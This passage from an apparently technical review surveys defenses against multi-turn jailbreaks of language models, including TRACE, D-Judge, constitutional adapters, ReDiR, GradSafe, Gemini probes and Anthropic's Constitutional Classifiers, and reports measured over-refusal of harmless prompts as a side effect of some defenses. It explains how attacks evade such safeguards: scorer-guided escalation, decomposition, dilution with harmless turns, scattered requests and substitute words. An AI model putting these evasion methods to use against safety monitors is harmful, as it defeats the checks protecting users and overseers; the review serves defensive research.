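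The same training on Qwen3-8B, a model from a different family, reduced average ASR from 77.0% to 13.8%. The trained Llama model lost little general ability, with scores on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning mostly within two points of the original's. The assessment makes every turn slower and more expensive. It averaged 251 tokens (word pieces) per turn in harmless conversations and 521 under attack, compared with 594 and 660 for STAIR.

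The harmless prompts are single messages, so they are a poor test of a defense that looks for patterns over several turns. TRACE could answer all of them and still misjudge a nurse who asks ten increasingly specific questions about overdoses. Miah and colleagues report that TRACE flagged almost no cues in harmless multi-turn conversations, but a conversation on an everyday subject contains little to flag.

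Attackers also succeed more often against TRACE when they can retry. Against an automated single-message attack, Llama with TRACE had an ASR of 11.7% within three attempts, 21.7% within five and 38.3% within ten. TRACE helped, since the undefended model's ASR within ten attempts was 90.8%, but the defended model's ASR was still rising when the test stopped.

Miah and colleagues ran all of these tests. The tests were adaptive in a weak sense, because the attackers reacted to the model's answers and refusals. TRACE remained effective, with an average ASR of 14.5% and no added refusals on the sensitive prompts. It has not been tested against attackers who know how it works, since the team ran each attack as its inventors had released it. The team acknowledges that someone who knows the cues could write messages that avoid them, or try to manipulate the hidden assessment.

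### Shorter attacks leave less to accumulate

Wei and colleagues also replayed successful multi-turn attacks and found that, on average, about half of the messages were unnecessary to reach the same result. This matters most for defenses that wait for evidence to build up. In the earlier four-turn example of the cumulative-sum rule, the last two turns alone would bring the total to 2.7, below the threshold of 3, so an attack shortened to those turns would raise no alarm.

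TRACE also depends partly on buildup. It flagged a cue in only 4% of turns at the start of attack conversations but in 85% by turn 7, when it declined 76% of requests. A shorter attack wouldn't weaken it much if most of the cues are in messages the attacker can't cut, and its results on single-message attacks suggest that it doesn't need a long history to refuse. A monitor like TurnGate is in principle less vulnerable to shorter attacks, because a reply that completes the harm does so whether it comes at turn 2 or turn 7.

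An attacker may have needed the extra messages to find the attack, even if the attack works without them. A defense that accumulates evidence can then catch an attacker who is still searching, if the search happens on the protected service and the defense pools evidence from the whole search. But test sets made of full-length recorded attacks probably overstate how much warning such a defense gets. SafeDream's average lead is only about one turn, so an attack that skips its opening messages could eliminate it.

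The replays also used attacks that lead up to one harmful reply. In a decomposition attack, by contrast, the earlier answers are parts of the result, so the attacker cannot drop those questions unless she already has the information from somewhere else.

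## Defenses that change the model's answers

TurnGate and TRACE decide whether a user should get an answer. D-Judge rewords every reply, instead of blocking any, so that an automated attacker misjudges how well the attack is going. Constitutional adapters are small add-ons to the chat model that change how it responds. The developers tested both D-Judge and the adapters against attackers who react to the model's replies, but did much less testing against attackers who know about the defense.

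### The score that guides an automated attack

Many automated multi-turn jailbreaks use a second language model as a scorer. After each reply, the scorer rates how close the reply comes to the harmful goal, for example from 1 to 5, and the attacking program revises its next message accordingly. Gong and colleagues describe the usual rule for moving on. If s_i is the score at turn i, the program goes on to the next turn when

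s_i > max(s_1, …, s_(i−1)),

which means that the reply has scored higher than every earlier one. Otherwise the program rewrites the same message and tries again until its attempts run out. A top score at any turn ends the attack, and the program reports success.

Reading the model's earlier replies can help attackers a great deal. In Jain and colleagues' control experiment, only attackers who could read them won any contests. The reply is the only thing the scorer receives from the defended service, so a defender can influence the score by changing how replies are worded.

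### Rewording a reply without changing its meaning

D-Judge passes each reply through a rewriter, a small language model built from Qwen3-4B, before the user receives it. The rewriter makes the reply sound more harmful while keeping its facts. A separate model then checks that the original and the new version imply each other. If the check fails, D-Judge tries again, up to five times.

In an example from the paper, someone asks about illegal ways to share copyrighted material. The original reply says that some people do this, mentions a few general methods and describes the legal penalties. The rewritten reply presents the same facts as instructions. Llama Guard's estimated probability that the reply is unsafe rose from 47% to nearly 100%, and a scorer's rating rose from 3 to 4 out of 5.

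The inflated scores disrupt the attack in two ways. If a harmless reply gets the top score, the program stops and falsely reports success. If the scores are high but below the top, the program can no longer measure its progress. Suppose three replies would have scored 1, 2 and 3, and rewriting raises them all to 4. The second and third no longer count as progress, so the program keeps revising messages that were working. Gong and colleagues found that rewriting only the first reply of a conversation was enough to lower attack success substantially.

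The defender doesn't know which scorer an attacker uses, and scorers differ in their scales and strictness. The team therefore trained the rewriter on comparisons, hoping that different scorers would rank two wordings in the same order even if their scores differ. They took 17,988 moderately harmful replies from a public collection, generated five versions of each that sounded more harmful and five that sounded less harmful, and had Llama Guard rate the results. Using pairs with the same meaning, they trained the rewriter to turn the milder version into the stronger one, and then to prefer whichever of two equivalent versions had the higher rating.

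### Results on five attack methods

The main results come from the GPT-4o comparison in which Gong and colleagues also tested the barrier function and TCA. Besides Crescendo and ActorBreaker, it used Chain of Attack, which moves gradually closer to the goal; Foot-in-the-Door, which inserts smaller steps after a refusal; and X-Teaming, which has language models devise a variety of strategies. Of the ten existing defenses used as baselines, Qwen3Guard, a model that judges each exchange separately, was the strongest on average.

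| Attack method | ASR, no defense | ASR, Qwen3Guard | ASR, D-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 81.8% | 54.7% | 12.0% |
| Chain of Attack | 75.5% | 54.1% | 6.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 37.1% | 20.1% | 2.5% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 24.1% | 15.1% | 5.0% |
| X-Teaming | 73.0% | 58.0% | 17.0% |
| Average | 58.3% | 40.4% | 8.6% |

*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProAct, which replaces refusals with harmless fake successes and averaged 42.4%. A version of D-Judge that used GPT-4.1-mini with carefully chosen instructions and no special training averaged 12.3%. Most of the protection therefore comes from misleading the scorer, and the training adds a little more.

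X-Teaming still had the highest attack success rate, 17.0%. Gong and colleagues think this is because it turns the scorer's feedback into a broader written critique before revising a message, so one misleading score affects it less. D-Judge also reduced X-Teaming's success rate on four other chat models, including a drop from 11.0% to 2.6% on GPT-5.4 and from 88.6% to 20.1% on Llama-3.3-70B.

Because D-Judge manipulates scorers, the team could not trust scores for the rewritten replies. They instead judged the model's original reply at the point where the attack ended. This is sensible, but it can miss some successes. If the model gives a harmful answer at turn 3 and the misled attack program continues to a harmless reply at turn 5, the attack may count as a failure even though the attacker has the answer.

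D-Judge also removes no harmful content. When the chat model produces a forbidden answer, the user receives the same facts in blunter language. A person reading the replies would notice the answer whatever its score, so the results are little evidence of how D-Judge would fare against human attackers like the testers in Li and colleagues' study. A decomposition attack would also work as well as before, because the employee who asks three factual questions about the northern office still gets all three facts.

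### The effect on ordinary answers

D-Judge rewrites every reply instead of refusing requests, so it has no false positive rate in the usual sense, but any loss of quality affects all users. With D-Judge, GPT-4's average score on MT-Bench fell from 8.99 to 8.34. The drop was largest in writing (9.65 to 8.25) and the humanities (9.95 to 8.65), while mathematics stayed at 6.80 and coding rose slightly.

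Gong and colleagues point out that the MT-Bench score may understate quality, because a language model assigns it and D-Judge is trained to change how such models rate text. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether replies follow instructions about their form, the share of prompts answered correctly was 77% with and without D-Judge. Both results can be right, since the rewriter may keep a requested format and still make an essay worse to read.

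Neither benchmark focuses on sensitive but legitimate questions, where the rewriter has the most to change. The rewriter is instructed to remove warnings and hedges and to use direct commands, so a nurse who asks about overdoses could get the same facts without the cautions. The meaning check may not prevent this, since it accepted the copyright example, in which a description became a set of instructions.

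The team compared the check with human judgments of whether each of 100 rewrites gave the same amount of usable information as the original. The check matched the human judgment on 73 rewrites. Of the rewrites it accepted, 90% preserved the information, according to the human judges.

Rewriting also takes time, about 5.4 milliseconds per token on the team's hardware. Replies average 1.5 attempts in normal conversations and 2.5 under attack, so a 500-token answer in a normal conversation takes about four seconds. The user can't read the reply as the model writes it, because the check needs the finished text.

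### An attacker who knows about the rewriting

Gong and colleagues ran several tests that bear on this question, all with X-Teaming, the strongest attack in their comparison:

| Attacker's setup | ASR, no defense | ASR, D-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, GPT-4o as scorer | 73.0% | 17.0% |
| Scorer told that replies may be rewritten | 72.2% | 17.0% |
| Attack continues after a top score | 73.0% | 30.8% |
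| Other scoring scale, GPT-4o as scorer | 51.6% | 6.4% |
| Other scoring scale, Gemini 3 Flash as scorer | 59.8% | 25.3% |
| Other scoring scale, GPT-5.4 as scorer | 65.2% | 34.8% |

Telling the scorer about the rewriting left the ASR at 17.0%, the same as in the main test, although the paper reports that this weakened the defense slightly. Letting the attacker continue after a top score nearly doubled the ASR. This change requires the attacker to suspect that a reported success may be false, which anyone who read the reply would soon discover.

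The choice of scorer mattered most. When the attacker used GPT-4o as the scorer, D-Judge cut successful attacks to about an eighth of the number against the undefended model, but with GPT-5.4, more than half of that number remained. An attacker could switch to GPT-5.4 simply because it is newer, without knowing anything about D-Judge.

The rewriter affects a wide range of scorers to some degree. In a separate test on single replies, it raised the score in 45% to 70% of cases across three models and three scoring scales, not counting replies that already had the top score. It also worked on two scorers that other researchers built to judge jailbreaks. But the defense depends on the scorer responding more to tone than to content, because the rewriter leaves the content unchanged. D-Judge should lose some of its effect as scorers get better at judging content, and the GPT-5.4 result is an early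 sign of this.

In case future scorers discount exaggerated language, Gong and colleagues trained a second rewriter that makes replies sound less harmful. With it, X-Teaming's ASR was 34.8%, and the attack needed 10.4 refinement steps instead of 7.6. They suggest alternating between the two rewriters but did not test this.

They also did not combine the changes in the table, for example by using a newer scorer in an attack that continues after a top score. Nor did they test an attacker who ignores the scores and follows a plan. *MT-JailBench*, whose design they followed, found that the way an attack generates its messages explains most of the variation in success, while refining messages and deciding when to move on add moderate gains. If that is right, an attacker who worked without feedback would still keep a good part of the success.

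Gong and colleagues concede that D-Judge is unlikely to work if the attacker prepares the messages on another model and never needs feedback from the defended one. This may be hard to do, because when Jain and colleagues replayed sequences found on one model, they seldom worked on others. It would be easier if the chat model were open-weight, since the attacker could prepare on an undefended copy.

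D-Judge cut attack success in every adaptive test that its developers ran, but attacks still succeeded about 25% to 35% of the time after fairly simple changes to the attacker. No outside team has reported testing it.

### Constitutional adapters

An operator can also change the chat model's tendencies while it runs. The simplest way is a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. Another is refusal steering, which pushes the model toward refusing by adding a fixed vector to its activations at every word. To get this vector, researchers subtract the model's average activations on harmless requests it answers from its average activations on harmful requests it refuses, then multiply the difference by a constant.

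In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) wanted a broader defense than pushing the model toward refusal. They first trained small add-ons on refused harmful requests and successful jailbreaks, but the add-ons worked poorly against unfamiliar jailbreaks. They then switched to text about good conduct in general. Claude Opus 5 wrote roughly 18,000 advice conversations and stories based on the constitution Anthropic publishes for Claude, which describes the values the model should have. None of these texts contains a jailbreak or a harmful request.

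Claude Opus 5 also wrote a control collection of the same size, based on a handbook about careful work that leaves out ethics. Training on any artificial text changes a model's style and can weaken its refusals. Lowet and Kurzeja train one add-on on each collection and subtract the control add-on from the other, which should cancel the effects of style and leave those of the constitution.

They built two forms. The weight adapter changes some of the model's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training. If W is a table of such weights, the adapted model uses

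W + α(B_C A_C − B_K A_K),

where the products B_C A_C and B_K A_K are the small changes learned from the constitution and the control text, and α sets the strength. The activation adapter leaves the weights alone and adds to the activations h instead:

h + α[f_C(h) − f_K(h)], with f(h) = max(0, w·h + b) v.

Here v is a learned direction, and w·h + b measures how strongly the current activations match a learned pattern. If the match is weak, f adds nothing, whereas refusal steering adds the same amount everywhere. Both adapters have about 330,000 to 430,000 parameters, compared with four billion in the model.

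### Two multi-turn attacks on a small model

The main tests used Qwen3.5-4B. An open model with its refusals removed acted as the attacker, using about 20 messages per goal for Crescendo and usually 21 to 27 for ActorAttack. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers and counted only specific, convincing ones as successes. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) calculated from the paper's results and averaged over three training runs per adapter. "Plain" adapters are trained on the constitution text without subtracting the control.

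| Defense | ASR, Crescendo | ASR, ActorAttack | Average improvement in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 95.0% | – |
| Constitution summary as system prompt | 98.6% | 91.7% | 2 |
| Safety instructions as system prompt | 96.0% | 90.1% | 4 |
| Refusal steering | 90.9% | 88.1% | 8 |
| Plain weight adapter | 88.6% | 77.0% | 14 |
| Plain activation adapter | 86.3% | 76.4% | 16 |
| Weight adapter minus control | 75.3% | 58.8% | 30 |
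| Activation adapter minus control | 83.9% | 51.0% | 30 |

Lowet and Kurzeja report these gains as about 15 points for the plain adapters and 30 for those with the control subtracted. Their description of the result as high defense success is generous, since the attackers still reached more than half of their goals in every case. The improvement over system prompts and refusal steering is still large. On three other small models, the effects were generally in the same direction but somewhat smaller and more variable.

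System prompts worked well against attackers who sent one message at a time and did not learn from the replies. When the attacker sent up to 75 randomly altered versions of a request, the safety prompt lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 76.1% to 15.6%. When the attacker revised single messages after reading the replies, the safety prompt lowered the ASR only from 44.3% to 26.2%. Refusal steering worked against both attacks, lowering the ASR of the second to about 4%, but it did little against the multi-turn attacks.

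The distance between the system prompt and the attack may be part of the reason. The team inserted up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book about horses between the system prompt and a single-message attack. As the inserted text grew, the system prompt protected the model less, until the model did worse than one without a system prompt. Adapters and refusal steering, which act at every word, kept working.

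The adapters have considerable side effects. The undefended model refused 5% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. With the control subtracted, the activation adapter refused about 26% and the weight adapter about 24%, compared with 15% for refusal steering. On a coding benchmark, the share of tasks solved fell from 45.8% to 38.1% with the activation adapter and to 25.0% with the weight adapter, but by only about two points with refusal steering. Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics fell by only a few points.

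The three training runs also differed widely. The activation adapter lowered Crescendo's ASR by 3.5, 14.3 and 28.2 points, while refusals on XSTest rose by 11, 20 and 32 points respectively. Part of the protection probably comes from the model refusing more readily. That can't explain all of it, because one weight adapter lowered the two ASRs by 22 and 29 points while adding only 7 points of refusals, a better tradeoff than refusal steering achieved.

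An operator can adjust α without retraining, so a service could raise it for users flagged by a monitor and keep it low for everyone else. That would limit the side effects for ordinary users, but it would make the defense depend on the monitor. In the multi-turn tests, the weight adapter offered a better trade-off than refusal steering at every strength the team tried, while the activation adapter did so only at full strength or above.

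### Adapting to the replies and adapting to the defense

Lowet and Kurzeja call Crescendo and ActorAttack adaptive, which is true in one sense. The attacking program chooses its next message based on each reply, and Crescendo backtracks after a refusal. But the program would do the same against any model, and it has no information that an adapter is present.

Suppose the employee asks when the northern office's lease ends, gets a vague answer, and rephrases the question. So far she is adapting to the reply. If she learns that the assistant rewords its answers to sound more revealing than they are, she can adapt to the defense by changing her method, ignoring the tone and comparing the facts. Nasr and colleagues make the same distinction between attackers who change their strategy to counter a particular defense and ready-made attack programs that researchers run unchanged.

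The two kinds of adaptation overlap, since an attacker who sees enough refusals may work out what triggers them without reading a description of the defense. But testing a defense against one kind doesn't show how well it holds up against the other. Results for Circuit Breakers differed widely. In Gong and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, it reduced the average attack success rate of the five multi-turn methods from 45.6% to 17.0%, and to 3.0% in combination with D-Judge. The attack that Nasr and colleagues chose for this defense reached 100%, although in a different setup.

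This distinction is especially important for a defense such as D-Judge, which is meant to spoil the feedback in the replies and so works best against attackers who depend on that feedback. A low ASR against them shows that the mechanism works, but gives little indication of what happens when an attacker stops trusting the feedback. The paper's closest test of this is the one without early stopping, where the ASR was 30.8%.

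Lowet and Kurzeja did not run attacks that optimize directly against the adapter, reasoning that the operator controls the model and users reach it only through an API. That is a fair reason to leave out attackers who can inspect the adapter's weights, but not those who know that the service uses an adapter and have learned from the published paper which kinds of attack it stops least well. The adapters remain untested against such attackers, and attackers without that knowledge already succeeded most of the time.

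## Whether harmless earlier turns hide a harmful request

When Lowet and Kurzeja inserted a long book between the safety instructions and the attack, the instructions protected the model less as the inserted text grew. Harmless text can weaken a monitor in the same way. Researchers can measure this effect by keeping the harmful request fixed, gradually adding harmless history, and counting how many attacks the defense still stops. They also have to count false alarms on harmless conversations of the same length.

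### Averages and maxima

Suppose a monitor scores each harmless turn 0.1 and the one harmful turn 0.9, and raises an alarm at 0.5. If it averages the scores over the conversation, two harmless turns are enough to bring the average down to 0.37 and avoid the alarm. If it takes the highest score instead, the result stays at 0.9 however many harmless turns the attacker adds. But then every turn of a harmless conversation is another chance for a false alarm.

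Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured both effects at Google DeepMind. They trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks, using no very long prompts in training. Then they tested the probes on attacks placed among up to about a million tokens of ordinary program code, and on similar long prompts without an attack. They also tested three Gemini models that read the whole prompt:

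| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long code missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average over the prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe, weighted average (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe, highest weighted average in any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe, highest single tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
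| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% |

The attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight, but its weights always add up to one. If each of *m* tokens that signal harm gets *r* times the weight of each of *n* ordinary tokens, their share of the total weight is rm/(rm + n). With r = 20 and m = 10, that share is 67% among 100 ordinary tokens and 2% among 10,000. When Kramár and colleagues included long prompts in the training, an attention probe missed only 1.3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, though the training took 22 times the resources. A weighted average can therefore withstand a lot of harmless text if it is trained on long prompts.

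The text added in this test was code, not conversation, and nobody tailored it to the probes. Dilution was only part of the problem, since the probe that looks for the worst ten tokens missed 26.3% of attacks that escalated over several turns, about three times its miss rate on short single prompts.

### Eight vectors for a whole history

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, present ReDiR, a defense for agents that compresses the whole history into a summary of fixed size. A user might ask an agent to list the folders in a directory and, some turns later, to delete everything on the list. Neither request mentions the directory and its deletion together. Before each action, ReDiR has a safety encoder read everything so far, including the agent's own actions and the results of its tools. The encoder is the agent's own language model with some small trained changes.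 It writes eight vectors, called safety embeddings, and the agent's unchanged model then chooses its next action from the history and these vectors together. With *X* for the history, *Q* for eight learned queries that collect the evidence, *g* for the encoder and *f* for the unchanged model:

Z = rescale(g([X; Q])), next action ~ f([X; Z])

The rescaling gives every vector in *Z* the typical length of a word's vector in the model.

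To train the encoder, Dai and colleagues restated each multi-turn task openly in a single request and sampled the same model's answers. An automatic check kept only the answers that clearly refused and ended the task. The encoder then learned to produce vectors that make the model refuse in the same way when it reads the original, spread-out version. The final training set had only 36 histories from 21 harmful tasks, all about handling files, and 20 harmless examples on which the vectors had to leave the model's behavior almost unchanged.

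On the 365 multi-turn tasks of the benchmark MT-AgentRisk, ReDiR lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 62.2% to 5.5% with Qwen3.5-9B, from 48.2% to 0% with Ministral-3-8B and from 65.8% to 7.9% with Gemma-4-E4B. The strongest competing defense left the ASR between 20.3% and 34.2%. The 365 tasks include the 55 file-handling tasks that supplied ReDiR's training data, but the results on 295 tasks with other tools were about as good (6.1%, 0% and 6.8%). ReDiR refused none of 50 harmless tasks, although with so few tasks the true false positive rate could still be about 6%. It helped much less against prompt injection, where the ASR with Qwen fell only from 20.7% to 13.1%.

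A fixed-size summary might be vulnerable to dilution because the same eight vectors have to describe three requests or three hundred, and information about harmless requests may displace evidence of harm. Even without added turns, ReDiR's ASR on 30 harmful tasks depended on the summary's size. It was 20% with one or two vectors, 3.3% with four, and zero with eight or 16. The encoder also gathers evidence by attention, so harmless text competes for weight as it does in the attention probe. Because of the rescaling, added history can't make the vectors shorter, but it could change their direction.

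Compressing messages can also make a defense raise more false alarms. One version of the detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* compared only summaries of the messages, without access to individual words. It caught 90.8% of attacks, nearly as many as the complete detector, but flagged 5.1% of harmless conversations, while the complete detector flagged 2.8%.

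### Up to eight harmless requests

Dai and colleagues tested this weakness directly. They inserted up to eight harmless requests just before the last, harmful one. Each made the agent look something up without changing anything, so the history also gained an action and its result. The inserted requests came from a fixed list for each domain, and a longer history always contained the shorter ones. The test used Qwen3.5-9B and ten harmful tasks in each of three domains, so ten percentage points in a domain stand for one task:

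| Harmless requests added | ASR, file handling | ASR, terminal | ASR, database | ASR, all 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 10% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| 8 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

At every length of harmless history, two or three of the 30 attacks succeeded, and Dai and colleagues conclude that adding such history does not systematically weaken ReDiR. The agent also stopped safely on 86.7% to 90.0% of the tasks at each length, so the low attack success rate doesn't come from agents getting stuck.

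In the file-handling tasks, no attack succeeded without added requests, and two or three in ten succeeded with them. The total stayed steady because the single successes in the other two domains disappeared. The increase in file handling could be chance, since a gap as large as none against three in ten would turn up about one time in five even if the added requests made no difference. We would also expect the increase to grow with the number of requests if more harmless text meant more dilution, but it didn't. On the other hand, ReDiR trained on file handling, so unfamiliar tools can't explain the failures there.

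Thirty tasks are too few to show a moderate loss of protection, since two successes in 30 are compatible with a true ASR anywhere from about 1% to 22%. Without any dilution, ReDiR's eight-vector design let through two of 30 attacks in the dilution test but none of 30 in the experiment on the number of vectors, which used the same three domains (perhaps with different tasks). The results varied as much between these two undiluted runs as they did within the dilution test.

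Dai and colleagues left out several things that an attacker could try. They inserted at most eight short harmless requests, a modest history for an agent that may work for hours. They also wrote these requests in advance, whereas an attacker could search for the ones that weaken the eight vectors most. They always inserted the requests in one block before the final request, never between the earlier harmful steps, and they didn't mix harmless text into the harmful requests themselves, a form of dilution that also concerns TwinGate. They didn't run harmless tasks with equally long histories, so the table has no false positive rate for each length.

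ReDiR has held up against an attacker who knew that it compresses the conversation history, but only in its developers' own test. The attacker in that test responded to the compression with one fixed kind of padding.

### The unsafe gradient

Gradient-based detection uses a different signal from the model. During training, developers measure a language model's loss on a text, which is high if the model gave the text's actual words a low probability. They then compute the gradient, which shows how much, and in which direction, a small change to each weight would move the loss. A detector can examine this gradient without using it to update the weights, as training does.

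*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) paired each prompt with the reply "Sure" and computed the gradient of the loss on that reply. On some of the model's weights, the gradients of harmful prompts pointed in similar directions, while those of harmless prompts did not. This may be because getting a safety-trained model to agree to any harmful request means undoing much the same part of its training.

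The detector needs only two harmful and two harmless example prompts. Xie and colleagues split the gradient of Llama-2 7B, an older open model, into about 2.5 million slices. They kept the slices on which the two harmful examples were much more similar to each other than to the harmless ones, about 12% of the row slices and 4% of the column slices. The average harmful gradient on these slices is the unsafe reference. For a new prompt, the detector computes the gradient with "Sure" as the response and averages its cosine similarity to the reference over the slices. Cosine similarity is 1 if two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The detector flagged prompts whose average was above 0.25.

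On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, GradSafe had an F1 score of 0.707, against 0.517 for Llama Guard, a model trained to detect harmful prompts. These were single prompts by people who did not know about the detector. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists GradSafe among the detectors that do not withstand attackers who optimize a single prompt against them.

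### The same detector in conversation

Sheta and Masoudi, working with one of GradSafe's original developers, applied GradSafe's scoring rule to conversations in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (September 2026). They moved a window of consecutive user messages through each conversation one message at a time, scored the messages in each window as one text, and kept the highest score. With a window of one, the detector judges every message alone. With a window as long as the conversation, it scores all the user's messages as a single prompt. It never reads the model's replies.

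The attacks were the 537 successful conversations that Li and colleagues' human testers had left behind. The harmless side consisted of 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, which the team chose to match the attacks in length. They also ran Crescendo, the automated method that escalates from harmless questions, and used the 149 conversations in which it succeeded. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing:

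| User messages scored together | Human testers, Llama 3.1 8B | Same, conversations of seven or more messages | Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | Human testers, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.862 | 0.502 | 0.561 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.863 | 0.365 | 0.564 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.837 | 0.305 | 0.573 |
| All | 0.738 | 0.741 | 0.316 | 0.591 |

On Llama, detection of the human testers' attacks fell steadily as the scored text grew. With a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless conversations, the detector caught 50.8% of attacks when it scored single messages and 32.0% when it scored the whole history. The drop was larger in long conversations, which contain more text besides the attack. Sheta and Masoudi attribute the pattern to harmless or unrelated turns that pull the gradient away from the unsafe reference.

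That explanation is plausible for Llama, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Unlike Dai and colleagues, the team didn't insert harmless turns into a fixed attack. The extra messages in a larger window come from the attack conversation, and some are probably part of the attack. The reference also comes from single prompts, so a long text may score badly because it differs from them rather than because it is mostly harmless. A reference built from conversations did no better (AUC 0.751 against 0.781), but that trial used only 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations. On Qwen, for which the team built a separate reference, the order was reversed and the full history did best, although no setting did much better than guessing.

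Dilution can't be the main reason the detector failed on Crescendo, because its AUC was already 0.502 when it scored each message alone. The user's messages in these attacks are neutral and formal, and the harmful content first appears in the model's reply, which the detector doesn't read. With larger windows, successful attacks scored lower than harmless conversations. Length may explain part of this. The Crescendo attacks averaged only about three user messages, while the harmless conversations matched the human testers' longer attacks and so gave the detector more windows in which to find a high score. But the full-history version computes only one score per conversation and did almost as badly.

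The choice of harmless conversations mattered more than the size of the window. Sheta and Masoudi first compared the human testers' attacks with 183 conversations that Gemini had written on subjects such as cooking and travel. A window of three messages reached an AUC of 0.984 with these conversations, against 0.761 with the WildChat ones. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the artificial conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. The artificial conversations were cleaner and shorter, mostly two turns long, and both differences may have contributed. ReDiR refused none of 50 harmless tasks, but it has not had a comparable test on real traffic.

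Sheta and Masoudi present their work as a study of the signal rather than of a complete defense, and they leave out attackers who optimize against the gradient score. The detector already fails as a defense for conversations, because it scores ordinary Crescendo attacks as just as harmless as real conversations. An attacker who knew about the detector would therefore hardly need to optimize against it.

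### Why one signal might outlast the other

No one has run ReDiR and the gradient detector on the same diluted conversations, so any explanation of the difference is an inference from their designs.

The gradient detector compares the direction of the whole gradient with a fixed reference, and all of the scored text affects that direction. Suppose the harmful message contributes a component of length 1 along the reference, and the other messages contribute a component of length *u* at right angles to it. The cosine between the gradient and the reference is then 1/√(1 + u²). It is 0.71 when the two components are equally long. When the harmless component is four times as long as the harmful one, the cosine is 0.24, just under the alarm level that Xie and colleagues used. Harmless messages can therefore bring the score below the alarm level without shrinking the harmful component.

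ReDiR's encoder can learn what to ignore. It was trained on histories in which the evidence was scattered over several turns, with a loss that rewarded vectors that still led to a refusal. Kramár and colleagues' attention probe offers some support for this explanation, because it also became much harder to dilute after they retrained it on long prompts. If the explanation is right, ReDiR's resistance to dilution should weaken as histories grow far beyond those in its small training set.

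ReDiR also doesn't rely on its vectors alone. The agent's model still reads the full history and, with Qwen, stopped safely on 35.9% of the attacks without any defense. If padding blurs the eight vectors, the model may still recognize the final request, which was always at the end of the history in the test. The gradient detector relies only on its score. The two studies therefore measured different things, since an ASR can stay low even if the vectors lose information, while any loss in the gradient signal lowers the AUC directly.

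The gradient detector did best on Llama when it judged each message alone, but neither this method nor a running total of turn-by-turn scores can catch a decomposition attack. To connect the employee's three questions, a defense has to read the conversation history, including any harmless questions she asks in between.

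## Safeguards in deployed products

Some companies already run classifiers on conversations with their products. The most detailed public account is the paper on Constitutional Classifiers++ by Cunningham and colleagues, which compares four versions of a safeguard for Anthropic's Claude models. All four guard only against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results don't apply to other kinds of misuse.

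### From separate checks to the whole exchange

The oldest version had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply, and neither had access to the other's input. Testers found that substitute words in the reply could get past this arrangement, and that an attacker could scatter the pieces of a request over a longer, harmless-looking text that the prompt classifier would not block.

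Both tricks also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues still consider the attacks worrying, because the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find variants that reduce accuracy less.

The next version used a single exchange classifier, which read each reply along with the conversation. This often exposed requests scattered across messages too, because the protected model combined the pieces in its answer. The team used its existing prompt classifier without special training. The new version cost about 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers because a larger model now read every reply.

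The paper describes no memory that carries over between conversations, so the classifier can accumulate evidence only within a session. Even then, it might miss a decomposition attack. It would see the employee's third question about the northern office together with the first two, but it would have to recognize that a reply that is harmless on its own completes something forbidden. TurnGate was trained to do this, whereas Cunningham and colleagues report no separate test of this ability.

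### The cheap check and the costly one

In the final version, a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it protects, screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them on to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Each z is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. Suppose a student's question about a toxic gas gets a 2 from the probe and a −3 from the classifier. The combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. This is below a threshold of zero, so the student gets an answer that the probe alone would have blocked.

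The probe's score still counts in the second stage because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human testers, the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with the Haiku classifier let through fewer attacks than using either alone. Patil's argument for stacking layers depends on evidence like this.

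Diluting the probe's score with harmless text is probably also hard, because the score is a moving average that gives the most weight to recent words. Harmless text far back in the conversation has little direct effect on the score, though it may still change the activations the probe reads. But the team cut the recorded conversations to 20,000 tokens, so the results don't show how the probe would handle prompts as long as those of Kramár and colleagues, which ran to about a million tokens.

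### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

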